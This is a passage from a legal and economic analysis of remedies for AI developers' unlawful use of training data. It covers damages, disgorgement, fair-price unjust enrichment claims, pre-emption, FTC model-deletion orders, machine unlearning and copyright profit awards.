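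Switching from damages to disgorgement when owners cannot prove their losses preserves the incentives that damages create only if developers cannot tell which remedy they will face. The damages courts award must also equal, on average, what they would have awarded if they had used damages in every case. Cases involving text archives may fail both conditions. If owners can almost never prove their losses, developers will expect disgorgement. If courts award damages only when losses are unusually large, the incentive to hold back will be too strong.

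Damages do not deter if nobody sues, even when the harm can be measured accurately. In the earlier example of a company that took data from 50 million people, each lost ten cents and none had a reason to go to court. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, treats this as a reason for courts to use punitive damages to charge wrongdoers for harm to people beyond the plaintiff.

### Gains taken from someone else

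When the gain really is larger than the harm, Polinsky and Shavell would let the act go ahead. But they count every dollar the wrongdoer gains as a benefit to society, and some gains are only transfers. Suppose $35m of the developer's extra $40m came from customers it took from a rival that had paid for its own data. Together the developer, the rival and the archive owner would be $5m worse off, leaving aside any benefit to customers. The developer would still be $30m ahead after paying the archive owner's damages, because it would owe the rival nothing.

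Polinsky and Shavell later made an exception for "socially illicit gains" from malicious acts, accepting in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that courts may need to deprive people of them. If someone enjoys hurting another person, few people would weigh that pleasure against the injury. A developer that copies archives to build a useful product is not malicious in this sense. Its supporters and critics disagree about how much of its profit comes from a better product and how much from not paying for data that its competitors bought.

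### Companies that cannot pay

Once damages exceed what the defendant owns, increasing them adds no deterrence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. She treats the threat of a $100,000 judgment exactly as she would a $30,000 one. Likewise, an electricity company with $100m of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it can never lose more than the $100m.

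A company's limited assets weaken Polinsky and Shavell's argument where it is strongest, when the harm is far larger than the gain. But damages can still deter a company that could not pay them in full. If a start-up with $5m could gain $1m by causing $50m of harm, the certainty of losing its $5m would be enough to stop it. If it had only a one in ten chance of losing the $5m, it would expect to lose $500,000 and would go ahead. Disgorgement requires a smaller sum, which the company is more likely to have, but a start-up that has already spent its profits cannot hand them over either.

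Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives people who can't pay full damages more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, care only makes a judgment less likely, but under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care isn't liable at all. Insurance could help too, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of her premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

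Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep small companies out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. An insurer could check whether a developer had bought licences, but would find it harder to tell whether engineers had filtered a dataset properly.

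### Adding to the damages

Punitive damages can make up for some of the harm that courts leave out of compensatory damages. Cooter thinks this may be one reason they developed. A court has no good way to put a price on the indignity of being punched in the nose while quietly drinking a beer, so it can add a sum and award it as punitive damages. Cooter would prefer courts to say openly that they are trying to compensate the victim in full.

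Juries have had little guidance on how much to add. Cooter reports that recent American punitive awards ranged from 0.1 to 410,000 times the compensatory damages. The Supreme Court has since used ten times the compensatory damages as a rough ceiling, which *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) argues makes no economic sense. The ceiling matters most when the proven loss is small. If the archive owner could prove a loss of only $1m, the developer would pay at most $11m in compensatory and punitive damages under the ceiling, and would keep $29m of its $40m gain.

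Calandrillo would allow punitive damages only where wrongdoers might escape liability, no matter how bad their conduct. Polinsky and Shavell largely agree but make an exception for malicious acts. They add that punishing a company often fails to punish the employees responsible and instead hurts its shareholders and customers.

Statutory damages, which US copyright law also provides, make it worth suing over small harms, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced the threat of them before it settled with authors over pirated books. But a fixed sum per work need not bear any relation to the owner's loss. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 works, its extra profit is $40m and the owners lose $100 each, or $10m in total. At $1,000 per work it would owe $100m, so it would not train, and society would lose the net gain of $30m, just as it would if the developer had to disgorge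 its whole profit. At $200 per work it would owe $20m and go ahead. To keep the advantage that Polinsky and Shavell claim for damages, a legislature would have to set the sum close to the typical loss, which is hard to prove.

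## The case for a fair price for training data

An owner who can prove neither her own loss nor the developer's profit may still be able to show what permission to use her data would have cost. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want American courts to make AI developers pay roughly that sum and no more. They think both outcomes available under copyright law are bad, because the remedies could end the industry if training infringes copyright, and owners get nothing if it is fair use. They argue that leaving owners unpaid would eventually hurt developers too, because writers would write less and models trained mostly on other models' output would deteriorate.

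### The unconscious patient

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan call a gain wrongful if it comes from a crime or a violation of someone's rights, like Elmer Palmer's inheritance, and rightful if the recipient paid for it or the other person agreed to give it. A gain that is neither is merely unjust, though many lawyers also use "unjust enrichment" for wrongful gains. Their example is again a doctor, Alice, who treats an unconscious stranger, Bob. Bob has done nothing wrong, but he has not paid, so he owes her the market price of the treatment.

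People who provide a benefit without arranging payment often have no claim, because courts assume that they chose to go unpaid. If a homeowner installs security cameras, his neighbours are safer but owe him nothing, since he could have asked them to contribute first. Alice had no time to ask, and doctors normally charge, so she has a claim. A passer-by with no medical training who saved Bob would get nothing, because courts assume that amateurs help for free.

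Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think authors did not give up their right to payment by publishing, so training on their work is not rightful enrichment. Other people uploaded some of the works without the authors' involvement. Authors who did publish online are unlikely to have agreed to a commercial use that might put them out of business, and many of them wrote before anyone could have imagined that a machine would learn from their work.

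Their reasons for not calling it wrongful are weaker. They argue that a model rarely reproduces the works it learned from, and that owners could otherwise claim disgorgement and statutory damages, which might make AI development "prohibitively costly". But whether a developer violated someone's rights does not depend on how expensive the remedy would be. The concern about cost also applies more to injunctions and statutory damages than to disgorgement, which is limited to net profit, although investors who expected to lose all profits would not fund the next model.

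### Paying for the work, whatever the result

Alice earns her fee even if Bob dies, because he owes her for the treatment itself. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would treat data the same way, so an author would not have to prove how much her book improved a model, which is often impossible. A developer that spends more than it earns would also owe the fee, though it would have no profits to disgorge.

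Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan go further and would not require proof that a particular work mattered to a particular model. It would be enough that creators made their work available and that developers had an interest in receiving it. The comparison with the doctor does not support this, because Alice can charge Bob only if she shows that she treated him, not merely that she was nearby. If authors did not have to show that the developer used their work, anyone who had ever published could claim. The argument is also hard to reconcile with their point that authors never offered their work for training. A more modest rule, under which the author proves that her work was in the dataset but not what it contributed, would keep most of the advantage.

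Courts would still need to set a price. Doctors have usual rates, but authors had no usual rate for training when developers first copied their work. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would have courts imagine the contract the two sides would have made, which they concede is highly speculative. To keep the total manageable, they would let courts require payment for the work of professionals, such as authors and reporters, and treat personal bloggers as having given up payment. But bloggers, like novelists, could not have foreseen AI training.

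Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, draw on English legal scholarship to reach a similar position. They ask whether the developer gained, whether it gained at the owner's expense, whether the gain was unjust, and whether the developer has a defence. The gain includes the licence fees the developer saved, and the owner's corresponding loss is the income from those fees. The gain is unjust if the owner never consented, or allowed the use by mistake, for instance by accepting terms of service without understanding them. Li and Lee like this approach because a developer could pay without admitting that it broke the law.

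Unlike Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, Li and Lee also welcome the fact that restitution can take profits larger than the owner's loss. It is doubtful that owners can recover such profits without proving a violation, because the awards they cite come from cases of infringed intellectual property and invaded privacy, where the claimant had proved one. Li and Lee also accept that fair use, if it covers training, could defeat an unjust enrichment claim as well as a copyright claim. A court would then have to decide whether training is fair use, the question they hoped to avoid.

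Li and Lee admit that working out how much a developer gained from particular data is extraordinarily hard, especially as models and datasets keep changing. They mention two measures proposed by the English scholar Peter Birks: an expense the defendant would inevitably have paid, and money it made from the benefit. In the archive example, the developer could have trained a weaker model without the archive, so under the first measure it can argue that no licence fee was inevitable and that it saved nothing. Under the second, its gain is the extra $40m it made.

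### The English licence fee

English courts already make copyright infringers pay a hypothetical licence fee, under the "user principle". Khan (2025), in *Damages Without Loss*, traces the principle to the 1974 case *Wrotham Park*. As Lord Nicholls recounted in *Blake*, a developer had built houses in breach of a covenant that benefited a neighbouring estate. The estate had lost no value, but the judge awarded its owner 5% of the developer's expected profit, as the price the owner could reasonably have charged for permission.

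In a copyright case, the court sets a fee by imagining a negotiation between a reasonable owner and a reasonable user just before the infringement. English lawyers class this fee as damages because it compensates the owner for losing the chance to sell permission. Courts prefer to work from real prices, and in a 2015 case over images the judge looked at what stock-image libraries charged. For AI training, Khan expects courts to consider comparable licences, how often the developer retrained its model, and whether a work was central or peripheral to the training. The last factor would again raise the question of what each work contributed. Khan also suggests that courts may use standard fees for simplicity, varying them with a work's length and genre, and these could become a tariff for AI training.

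Unlike the fee that Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose, the English fee is available only to an owner who proves infringement. She can ask for an account of profits instead, and if the infringement was flagrant, the court can add further damages to the fee. The fair price is therefore a minimum for her, whereas Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think the developer should never owe more than that.

### Asking first or paying later

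In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways the law can protect what people own. Under a property rule, nobody may take the thing without the owner's consent, so the owner can name her price or refuse to sell. Courts enforce this with injunctions or heavy penalties. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the thing and pay a price that a court sets. Copyright normally works as a property rule, but Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want a liability rule for AI training.

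The usual argument for a liability rule is the difficulty of bargaining with so many owners. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan add that neither side understood what it would be bargaining over until the models existed. The models now exist, and Li and Lee report that companies such as Google and OpenAI have begun to buy expensive licences. The case for a liability rule is now much weaker for newspapers and book publishers than for the scattered people who wrote millions of web pages.

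In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose strengthening the property rule instead, with a "learnright", an exclusive right to license AI training on one's work. They expect the market to produce fair terms because AI can learn from so many sources. A learnright would keep the owner's power to refuse, but it would not make millions of small owners easier to find.

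A liability rule weakens the incentive to ask for permission. Suppose the archive owner is willing to sell, and the market price and the court's price are both $20m.

| What the developer does | Developer keeps |
|---|---|
| Does without the archive | $60m |
| Buys a licence | $80m |
| Takes the archive, and the owner sues and wins | $80m |
| Takes the archive, and nobody sues | $100m |

Legal costs aside, the developer never does worse by taking the archive than by buying a licence, and sometimes it does $20m better. Even if the owner is certain to sue and win, the developer pays years later than it would for a licence. If the owner refused to sell, the developer could take the archive anyway and end up $20m ahead of the lawful alternative, so the refusal would achieve nothing.

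The court's price would also affect the market, because no developer would offer much more for a licence than it expected a court to charge. Courts looking for market evidence would increasingly find prices shaped by their own earlier awards. An award that was too low could keep prices low for years.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan could reply that they do not regard training as a wrong and have no wish to deter it. They want to pay creators enough to keep them creating. But even a fair price should discourage a developer from taking data when the taking does more harm than good, and theirs may not, because they hold that the fee must, by definition, let developers carry on training. Suppose the archive would add only $5m to the developer's profit and cost the owner $10m. No price would suit both. If the court charged only what the developer would have agreed to pay, less than $5m, the developer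 would take the archive, and together the two would be $5m worse off. If the court never set the fee below the owner's loss, the developer would leave the archive alone. That rule would also protect the owner, but she would have to prove her loss, which the fee was meant to make unnecessary.

An English court can discourage deliberate taking by adding damages for flagrant infringement. In the archive example, the court would have to add more than $20m to the $20m fee to leave the developer worse off than if it had obeyed the owner's refusal.

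### Pre-emption

The main legal obstacle in the United States is pre-emption. Unjust enrichment is a state-law claim, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces state claims that concern the kinds of work copyright covers and protect a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work. A claim can avoid pre-emption if it requires proof of an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

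Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and more than 40 other titles and brands, claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles without paying. The company argued that its claim concerned the use of the articles to develop a new technology, not their reproduction. In December 2025 the federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He found the distinction unpersuasive because Ziff Davis was still complaining about the unauthorised use of copyrighted works, and he followed a line of decisions that included a 2004 appeal court ruling.

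OpenAI (2025) had relied on the same ruling in its brief. The appeal judges in that case reasoned that having to prove enrichment narrows a claim but does not change its nature. OpenAI added that every court to consider such claims over AI training had dismissed them, in cases against GitHub, Stability AI and Meta.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan set out their answer before Stein ruled. They divide AI development into assembling a dataset, training the model and generating output. They leave the first and last stages to copyright law, because assembling a dataset involves copying and some output may copy too. In their view, training itself neither copies a work nor creates a new version of one, and the finished model is more like a new author than a new book. A claim about training would therefore protect the time and effort that creators put in, which copyright does not protect.

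For support, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan cite a 2022 appeal involving Genius, a website that accused Google of taking its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius lost, but they think the judges showed future claimants how to phrase a claim about labour. That is a generous reading, because Genius did argue that it was protecting its investment of time and labour, and the judges replied that its own complaint contradicted this.

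Stein did not discuss the division into stages, and another court could accept it. But he rejected a very similar argument, and the division's factual premise is open to dispute. Khan says training involves repeated copying, each instance of which may count as reproduction under British law. Even if Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan are right about training, a developer that assembled its own dataset could face copyright claims for doing so. By their own account, developers escape injunctions and statutory damages only if assembling datasets and generating output are fair use. Their proposal would give owners something even if they lost on copyright, but developers would have no protection if the owners won.

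One unjust enrichment claim over AI training has survived a pre-emption argument. Reddit, the online forum network, sued Anthropic in a California state court for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. The law firm Loeb & Loeb writes in *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) that the unjust enrichment claim escaped pre-emption because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, lists further allegations that Thompson relied on, including that Anthropic broke contractual limits on access, in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026).

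Thompson decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic owes anything. Her reasoning still poses a problem for the fair-price proposal. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan designed their claim for developers that have done nothing wrong, but Reddit's claim survived because Reddit alleged serious misconduct. An owner who can prove such misconduct has less reason to seek only a fair price.

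Laws other than copyright can also displace unjust enrichment claims. Li and Lee describe a case in which two voice actors accused the company Lovo of training a speech model on their voices without permission. The judge dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because a New York statute on the commercial use of a person's identity already covered the subject.

The obstacle is smaller outside the United States. Li and Lee write that most common-law countries have no comparable rule, and that English law allows an unjust enrichment claim alongside one for copyright infringement. In Ontario, the Toronto Star and other newspaper publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract. Sookman (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, but it has yet to decide whether Canadian copyright law applies to what OpenAI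 did.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think foreign enforcement is another advantage of their approach. A country's copyright law applies only within its borders, so a strict American copyright rule would mainly burden American developers. But a foreign company's home courts could in principle enforce an American judgment for unjust enrichment against it. If Chinese courts were willing to do so, this would partly address the US Department of Justice's worry about losing ground to China.

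They also have a fallback that pre-emption does not affect. A court could decide the case under copyright law but limit the award to the fair price that unjust enrichment would have produced. Owners would have to prove infringement, and judges would have to be willing to withhold the stronger remedies copyright law provides.

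## The case for deleting the model

A developer that pays damages or a licence fee, or gives up its profits, still keeps its model. Since 2019 the FTC has instead ordered some companies to destroy models they built with unlawfully obtained data. Its officials called this algorithmic disgorgement because they saw the model as the profit from the wrongdoing. Unlike ordinary disgorgement, it gives nothing to the victim or the government.

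### From Cambridge Analytica to OkCupid

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, objecting that Google would keep a predictive algorithm that "ill-gotten data" had made more valuable (Wilf-Townsend, *The Deletion Remedy*, 2025).

Two months later the FTC made its first deletion order, against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that built psychological profiles of voters. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025), the firm used an app to collect data on more than 50 million Facebook users, despite a promise in the app to collect nothing that identified them. The FTC told the firm to delete the data and everything derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The firm had already shut down, so it lost nothing from the order.

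The next company, Everalbum, ran a photo-storage app that turned on face recognition by default. Everalbum trained its own face-recognition software on users' photos and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Although it had combined users' photos with public datasets, the FTC made it destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' face data. Later orders use similar wording.

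| Company and year | Data | What it had to delete | Money ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles | The data and any algorithms derived from it | None |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos and face data | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without consent, and models | None |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Children's health and contact details | Data collected without parents' consent, and models | Civil penalty |
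| Edmodo, 2023 | Schoolchildren's personal data | Data collected without parents' consent, and models | Civil penalty |
| Ring, 2023 | Video from customers' home cameras | Recordings and face data from before March 2018, and models unless deletion was technically infeasible | Yes |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Images of shoppers | The images and any models derived from them | None |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Phone location data | The data and any models developed from it | None |
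| Cerebral, 2024 | Patients' data | The data and any models developed from it | Yes, including a civil penalty |
| Avast, 2024 | Browsing histories | The data and any models or software based on it | $16.5m |
| Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Phone location data | The data and any models developed from it | None |

The FTC appears to have ordered no company to delete a model since January 2025. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million user photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its privacy policy. The order bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). OkCupid paid no fine. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, then certified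 to the agency that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

The FTC still tells companies to delete data. It did so in June 2026 after a breach at an education company exposed the records of more than 10 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). But Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained open.

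None of these companies fought its order in court. Cambridge Analytica did not respond, and the others settled. When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared, no court had ruled on the remedy, though one has since refused to order Google's models destroyed. The FTC's authority to demand deletion is therefore largely untested. Wilf-Townsend thinks this authority survives the 2021 decision that took away the agency's main power to obtain money, because deletion is not a payment and concerns future use of the model. Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend and Lee in the online law journal Jotwell, suggests that the commissioners may have been trying to replace the power they had lost.

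### What a fine leaves behind

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Once training ends, the developer can delete the data and go on selling the model, so an order to delete only the data may let it keep most of what it wanted. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* says that algorithms "become the product of that data". On this view, deleting the model takes away the gain in the form in which the developer holds it.

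Deletion also means the court does not have to calculate the developer's profits. Under the FTC's wording, a judge needs to find only that the developer used unlawful data to train the model. The remedy therefore works even against a developer with no net profit, and for people who cannot put a price on their lost privacy.

Fines and damages also leave the wrongdoer with its lead over competitors. Wilf-Townsend points out that an existing model can help to build the next one, for example by generating training material. A developer that has paid for past conduct and faces no further charge will keep using the model, which may cause further harm to people whose data is in it. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text verbatim from ChatGPT, and some of the text extracted from such models includes names and addresses.

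However, deletion takes nothing that the company has already earned. Clarifai received the OkCupid photos in 2014 and certified their deletion in 2026, so it had twelve years to benefit from them. A developer that replaces its models every year loses little if it has to delete one three years later. An order to delete every model developed "in part" with the data would also cover successors trained on the same data, but it is less clear whether it would cover a successor trained only on the old model's answers. To deter such a developer, a court would usually have to take money as well.

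### A thousandth of the data

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that deletion doesn't depend on how much the unlawful data contributed to the model. He calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful item is enough to require deleting the whole model. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, although people mostly use it for tasks such as writing code and translating documents.

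Suppose a developer has a model worth $500m, and 0.1% of its training data is unlawful. Training a replacement without that data would cost $100m. If the developer had to switch off the old model before the replacement was ready, it would lose another $50m in sales. If the unlawful data is ordinary text, worth about as much as any other 0.1%, it contributed $0.5m. If it is instead specialised legal material, without which the model would be worth only $200m, it contributed $300m.

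| What the court orders | Developer loses if the data is ordinary | Developer loses if the data is specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model and build no replacement | $500m | $500m |
| Delete the model now, then retrain without the data | $150.5m | $450m |
| Retrain without the data, then delete the old model | $100.5m | $400m |
| Pay what the data contributed | $0.5m | $300m |

Even the gentler retraining order costs the developer about 200 times the value the data contributed if the data is ordinary, but only a third more than that value if it is specialised, which is not much of a penalty for a deliberate taking. The volume of data is the same in both cases, so the share of unlawful data is by itself a poor guide to whether deletion is fair.

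None of the first three orders pays the owner anything, but the owner could profit by agreeing not to enforce one. With ordinary data, a developer facing immediate deletion would pay up to $150.5m to avoid it. Wilf-Townsend fears that anyone with a claim to even a tiny part of the training data could use this threat to extract a settlement unrelated to any harm. Nobody would then invest in large models, even if their benefits to society far exceeded their costs. Payment has the opposite weakness of demanding too little, since $0.5m only cancels the developer's gain.

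Wilf-Townsend wants judges to keep deletion in proportion to the wrong, as they already do with disgorgement. They would start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica's models, deletion is appropriate.

If most of the value came from elsewhere, Wilf-Townsend would have the judge consider whether the developer knew it was breaking the law. A developer that repeatedly ignored its obligations might still lose its model, but one that relied on a supplier's assurances that seemed honest should not. The judge would also compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including any harm to the public, and consider whether a narrower order would be enough.

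The comparison of harms draws on cases about buildings that cross a property line. Courts usually order the owner to remove the intruding part, but they often let it stand and make the owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder made an honest mistake. A model is much like the buildings that courts let stand if only 0.1% of its training data was unlawful, and that data was ordinary and bought in good faith. The case for deletion is stronger if the model keeps disclosing someone's medical history and only deletion will stop it.

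Culpability is a weaker reason for deletion than for a larger payment. A court can increase a payment gradually as the conduct gets worse, but it can't destroy 30% of a model. In the example with ordinary data, a deliberate wrongdoer might deserve to pay ten or even fifty times the $0.5m, but deletion would cost it at least 200 times that sum.

Kaminski objects that valuing the data's contribution would bring back the accounting that deletion was supposed to avoid. That is true of intermediate cases, such as a general model that a developer has adapted with a small, valuable and unlawful dataset. But a rough estimate is enough when the data clearly accounts for most or very little of the model's value. A court would not need expert evidence, for example, to see that one novel accounts for little of GPT-4's value.

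### Companies that did nothing wrong

Lee objects that deletion often punishes the wrong company. One firm may collect the data, another train the model, and hundreds more build products on it. If the collector broke the law but assured the developer that it hadn't, deleting the model costs the collector nothing, while the developer loses its investment and its customers lose a service they may depend on.

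Deletion can take little from a wrongdoer, as the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows. Rite Aid used face recognition supplied by other companies to look for shoplifters, and its staff stopped innocent customers, including an eleven-year-old girl. Because Rite Aid did not develop models itself, the order to delete any models "derived in whole or in part" from its images, quoted by Mintz (2024), probably took nothing it valued. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which addressed the wrong much more directly.

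The OkCupid case fits Lee's argument even better, because the company that broke its promise to users paid nothing, while a company the FTC had not accused gave up its models. South Korea's privacy regulator divided the burden more sensibly in January 2025. According to Lee, it found that KakaoPay and Apple Pay had passed the data of about 40 million people to the payment company Alipay without proper consent, and that Alipay had used the data to build a model predicting who would run short of money. The regulator fined KakaoPay and Apple Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

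For a widely used model, the effect on customers is the more serious problem. Lee compares deletion with a product recall, which regulators usually limit to products with the defect. If a résumé-screening tool built on a general language model discriminates against women, destroying that model would also disable a properly working email summariser built on it.

How much deletion harms customers depends on how easily they can switch to another model. Lee notes that a business that has only written instructions for a chatbot could switch easily, whereas one that has trained the model further on its own data could not switch as easily. A court could reduce the harm by giving customers time to move. It would be unwise to spare every popular model, because a developer could then avoid deletion by signing up customers quickly.

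When anyone can download a model's weights, deletion may punish the developer without protecting the victim. Wilf-Townsend notes that a deletion order against Meta would not reach the copies of its Llama models that other people already hold.

### The New York Times's request

The Times bases its request for the destruction of OpenAI's models on section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which allows a court to order the destruction of articles that can be used to make unlawful copies. A model that can reproduce newspaper stories arguably qualifies. But the section does not require destruction, and judges first apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. The Times would have to show that it has suffered an injury that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardships favours destruction, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

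Roberts sees a difficulty in showing that the injury is irreparable, because past offers to license such material suggest that money can repair it. She thinks complete destruction is possible but in most cases would "exceed the taint", since lawful and unlawful learning are probably mixed in the same model. She would limit any erasure to what the infringing material caused, and would not use it as a punishment. If The Times proves its case, she thinks partial destruction may be justified as far as it is feasible.

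Wilf-Townsend's *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), an early version of the argument, gave the Times case as an example of disproportionate deletion. In the 2025 article, Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in a huge portion of its training data. The concession matters because the Times is one of many owners suing. Its articles may be a small part of the data, but all the plaintiffs' works together could be a large part, and Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts deal with such claims collectively.

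The parties were still exchanging evidence in discovery when Roberts wrote in 2026, and the case was still pending in November. No judge has decided whether OpenAI infringed the newspaper's copyright by training on its articles, so the request for destruction has not been granted. OpenAI has also replaced the models it was selling when the Times sued in December 2023, so an order to destroy models would now matter mainly if it covered their successors.

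### Making a model forget

Partial destruction would require removing one source's influence from a finished model, which computer scientists call machine unlearning. Some methods require the developer to divide the data into parts before training and train a separate model on each, so that it can later retrain only the affected model. Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, which is roughly the reverse of training. These are more useful to a court, because a developer that took data unlawfully is unlikely to have prepared for its removal.

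Unlearning methods do not yet work well enough to replace retraining. Wilf-Townsend cites tests published by Weijia Shi and colleagues in 2024, in which these methods generally failed to prevent leaks of private information and could make the model worse at other tasks. Filters that block particular answers are easier to add, but determined users can sometimes get around them. A court would also find it hard to check whether the information was gone from a model or merely no longer appeared in its answers to ordinary questions.

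Better unlearning methods would solve only part of the problem. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, so that the altered model behaves exactly like one retrained without the data. The paper argues that the developer would still be liable for infringing copyright when it copied the works. A thief who returns stolen property may get a lighter punishment but has still committed a theft. The argument assumes that unlicensed training is infringement, which American courts have not settled.

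This is a good reason not to accept unlearning as a defence, but a court choosing a remedy has already found the developer liable. As a remedy, unlearning would cost the developer too little. In the hypothetical case, perfect unlearning would save the developer the $100m cost of retraining and let it keep everything it had earned from the data so far. Unlearning could stop future harm, but the court would also have to order a payment to deter further takings.

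A more practical compromise is to bar the developer from using the data in its next model. The FTC did something similar in 2023, after accusing Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings to train speech models. Amazon could keep its existing models but could not use the recordings it deleted to create or improve others. Developers replace their models anyway, so such an order adds little to the cost of training. Combined with filters and a payment, it would suit the ordinary-data case far better than deleting the model. The developer would still benefit from the data until the replacement was ready. It might benefit for longer if it trained the new model on the old one's answers, so the court would have to forbid that too.

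## When a court may take an AI developer's profits

A court may take a developer's profits only if a law authorizes it. Congress has passed no statute on the profits of AI training, so claimants rely on laws written for copyright infringement, securities fraud, misleading advertising and invasions of privacy. The table lists the main options under American law.

| Route | Who may claim | What the claimant must prove | Most the court can award |
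|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: damages plus profits | The copyright owner | Infringement, and revenue connected with it | Her loss plus the profits due to the infringement |
| Copyright: statutory damages | An owner who registered in time | Infringement | $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if it was wilful |
| Securities law | The SEC | A violation of investors' rights, and a gain from it | Net profit |
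| Federal consumer law | The FTC | Breach of a specific rule, or dishonest conduct after a separate agency ruling | Repayment of what consumers lost |
| Privacy law in California | The person whose data the company took | A violation of her rights and, in federal court, that damages are inadequate | The profit from the misuse |

Trade secret law and the law against breaking digital locks also allow awards of profits.

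### Damages plus profits

Copyright is the most important route for owners of text and images, because pre-emption usually blocks a separate claim for unjust enrichment. Section 504 of the Copyright Act, reproduced in Stanford's *Chapter 5*, lets an owner recover either her actual damages and "any additional profits of the infringer", or statutory damages. She may switch to statutory damages at any time before final judgment, so she can see the evidence on profits before she decides.

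The word "additional" prevents double counting. In the archive example, the owner lost $10m in sales and the developer made $40m more than it would have made lawfully. If the owner's customers moved to the developer, the $10m is already part of the $40m, and the court counts it once. If the loss and the gain are separate, the owner can recover both, so the developer pays $50m and ends up $10m worse off than if it had left the archive alone. Disgorgement of the extra profit alone would not leave the developer worse off for infringing. American copyright law can, but only when the owner can prove a loss that is not already part of that profit.

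The burden of proof also favours the owner, who has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its costs and how much of its profit came from something other than the copied work. Suppose the archive developer earned $300m in revenue and spent $200m. If it documents its spending but cannot show what it would have earned without the archive, the court could take the whole $100m profit instead of $40m.

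Owners must start from revenue that is reasonably connected to the infringement. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York refused, for this reason, to let a designer start from the total revenue of the clothing chain Gap, which had shown his eyewear in an advertisement without his permission. A newspaper suing Microsoft could probably start from sales of AI products, but not from sales of all the company's products.

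A judge sets the award of profits. In *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al*, a case over facial-capture software used in making a Disney film, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the software's owner had no right to a jury on its claim for Disney's profits, because that remedy is equitable. The judge let a jury advise him on the amount but was free to ignore its advice.

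### A sum for every work

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), the court awards statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know and had no reason to know that it was infringing.

Statutory damages usually depend more on the number of works infringed than on the number of copies made. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *With statutory damages the shadow library strategy offers the same potential amount* (2025), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits, explains that an infringer owes one award per work, however many times it copied the work. The authors who sued Anthropic objected both to its collection of pirated books and to its training on them, but winning both claims would have earned them no more per book than winning one. According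 to the post, they would probably have received less by claiming a lost licence fee and a share of the profits.

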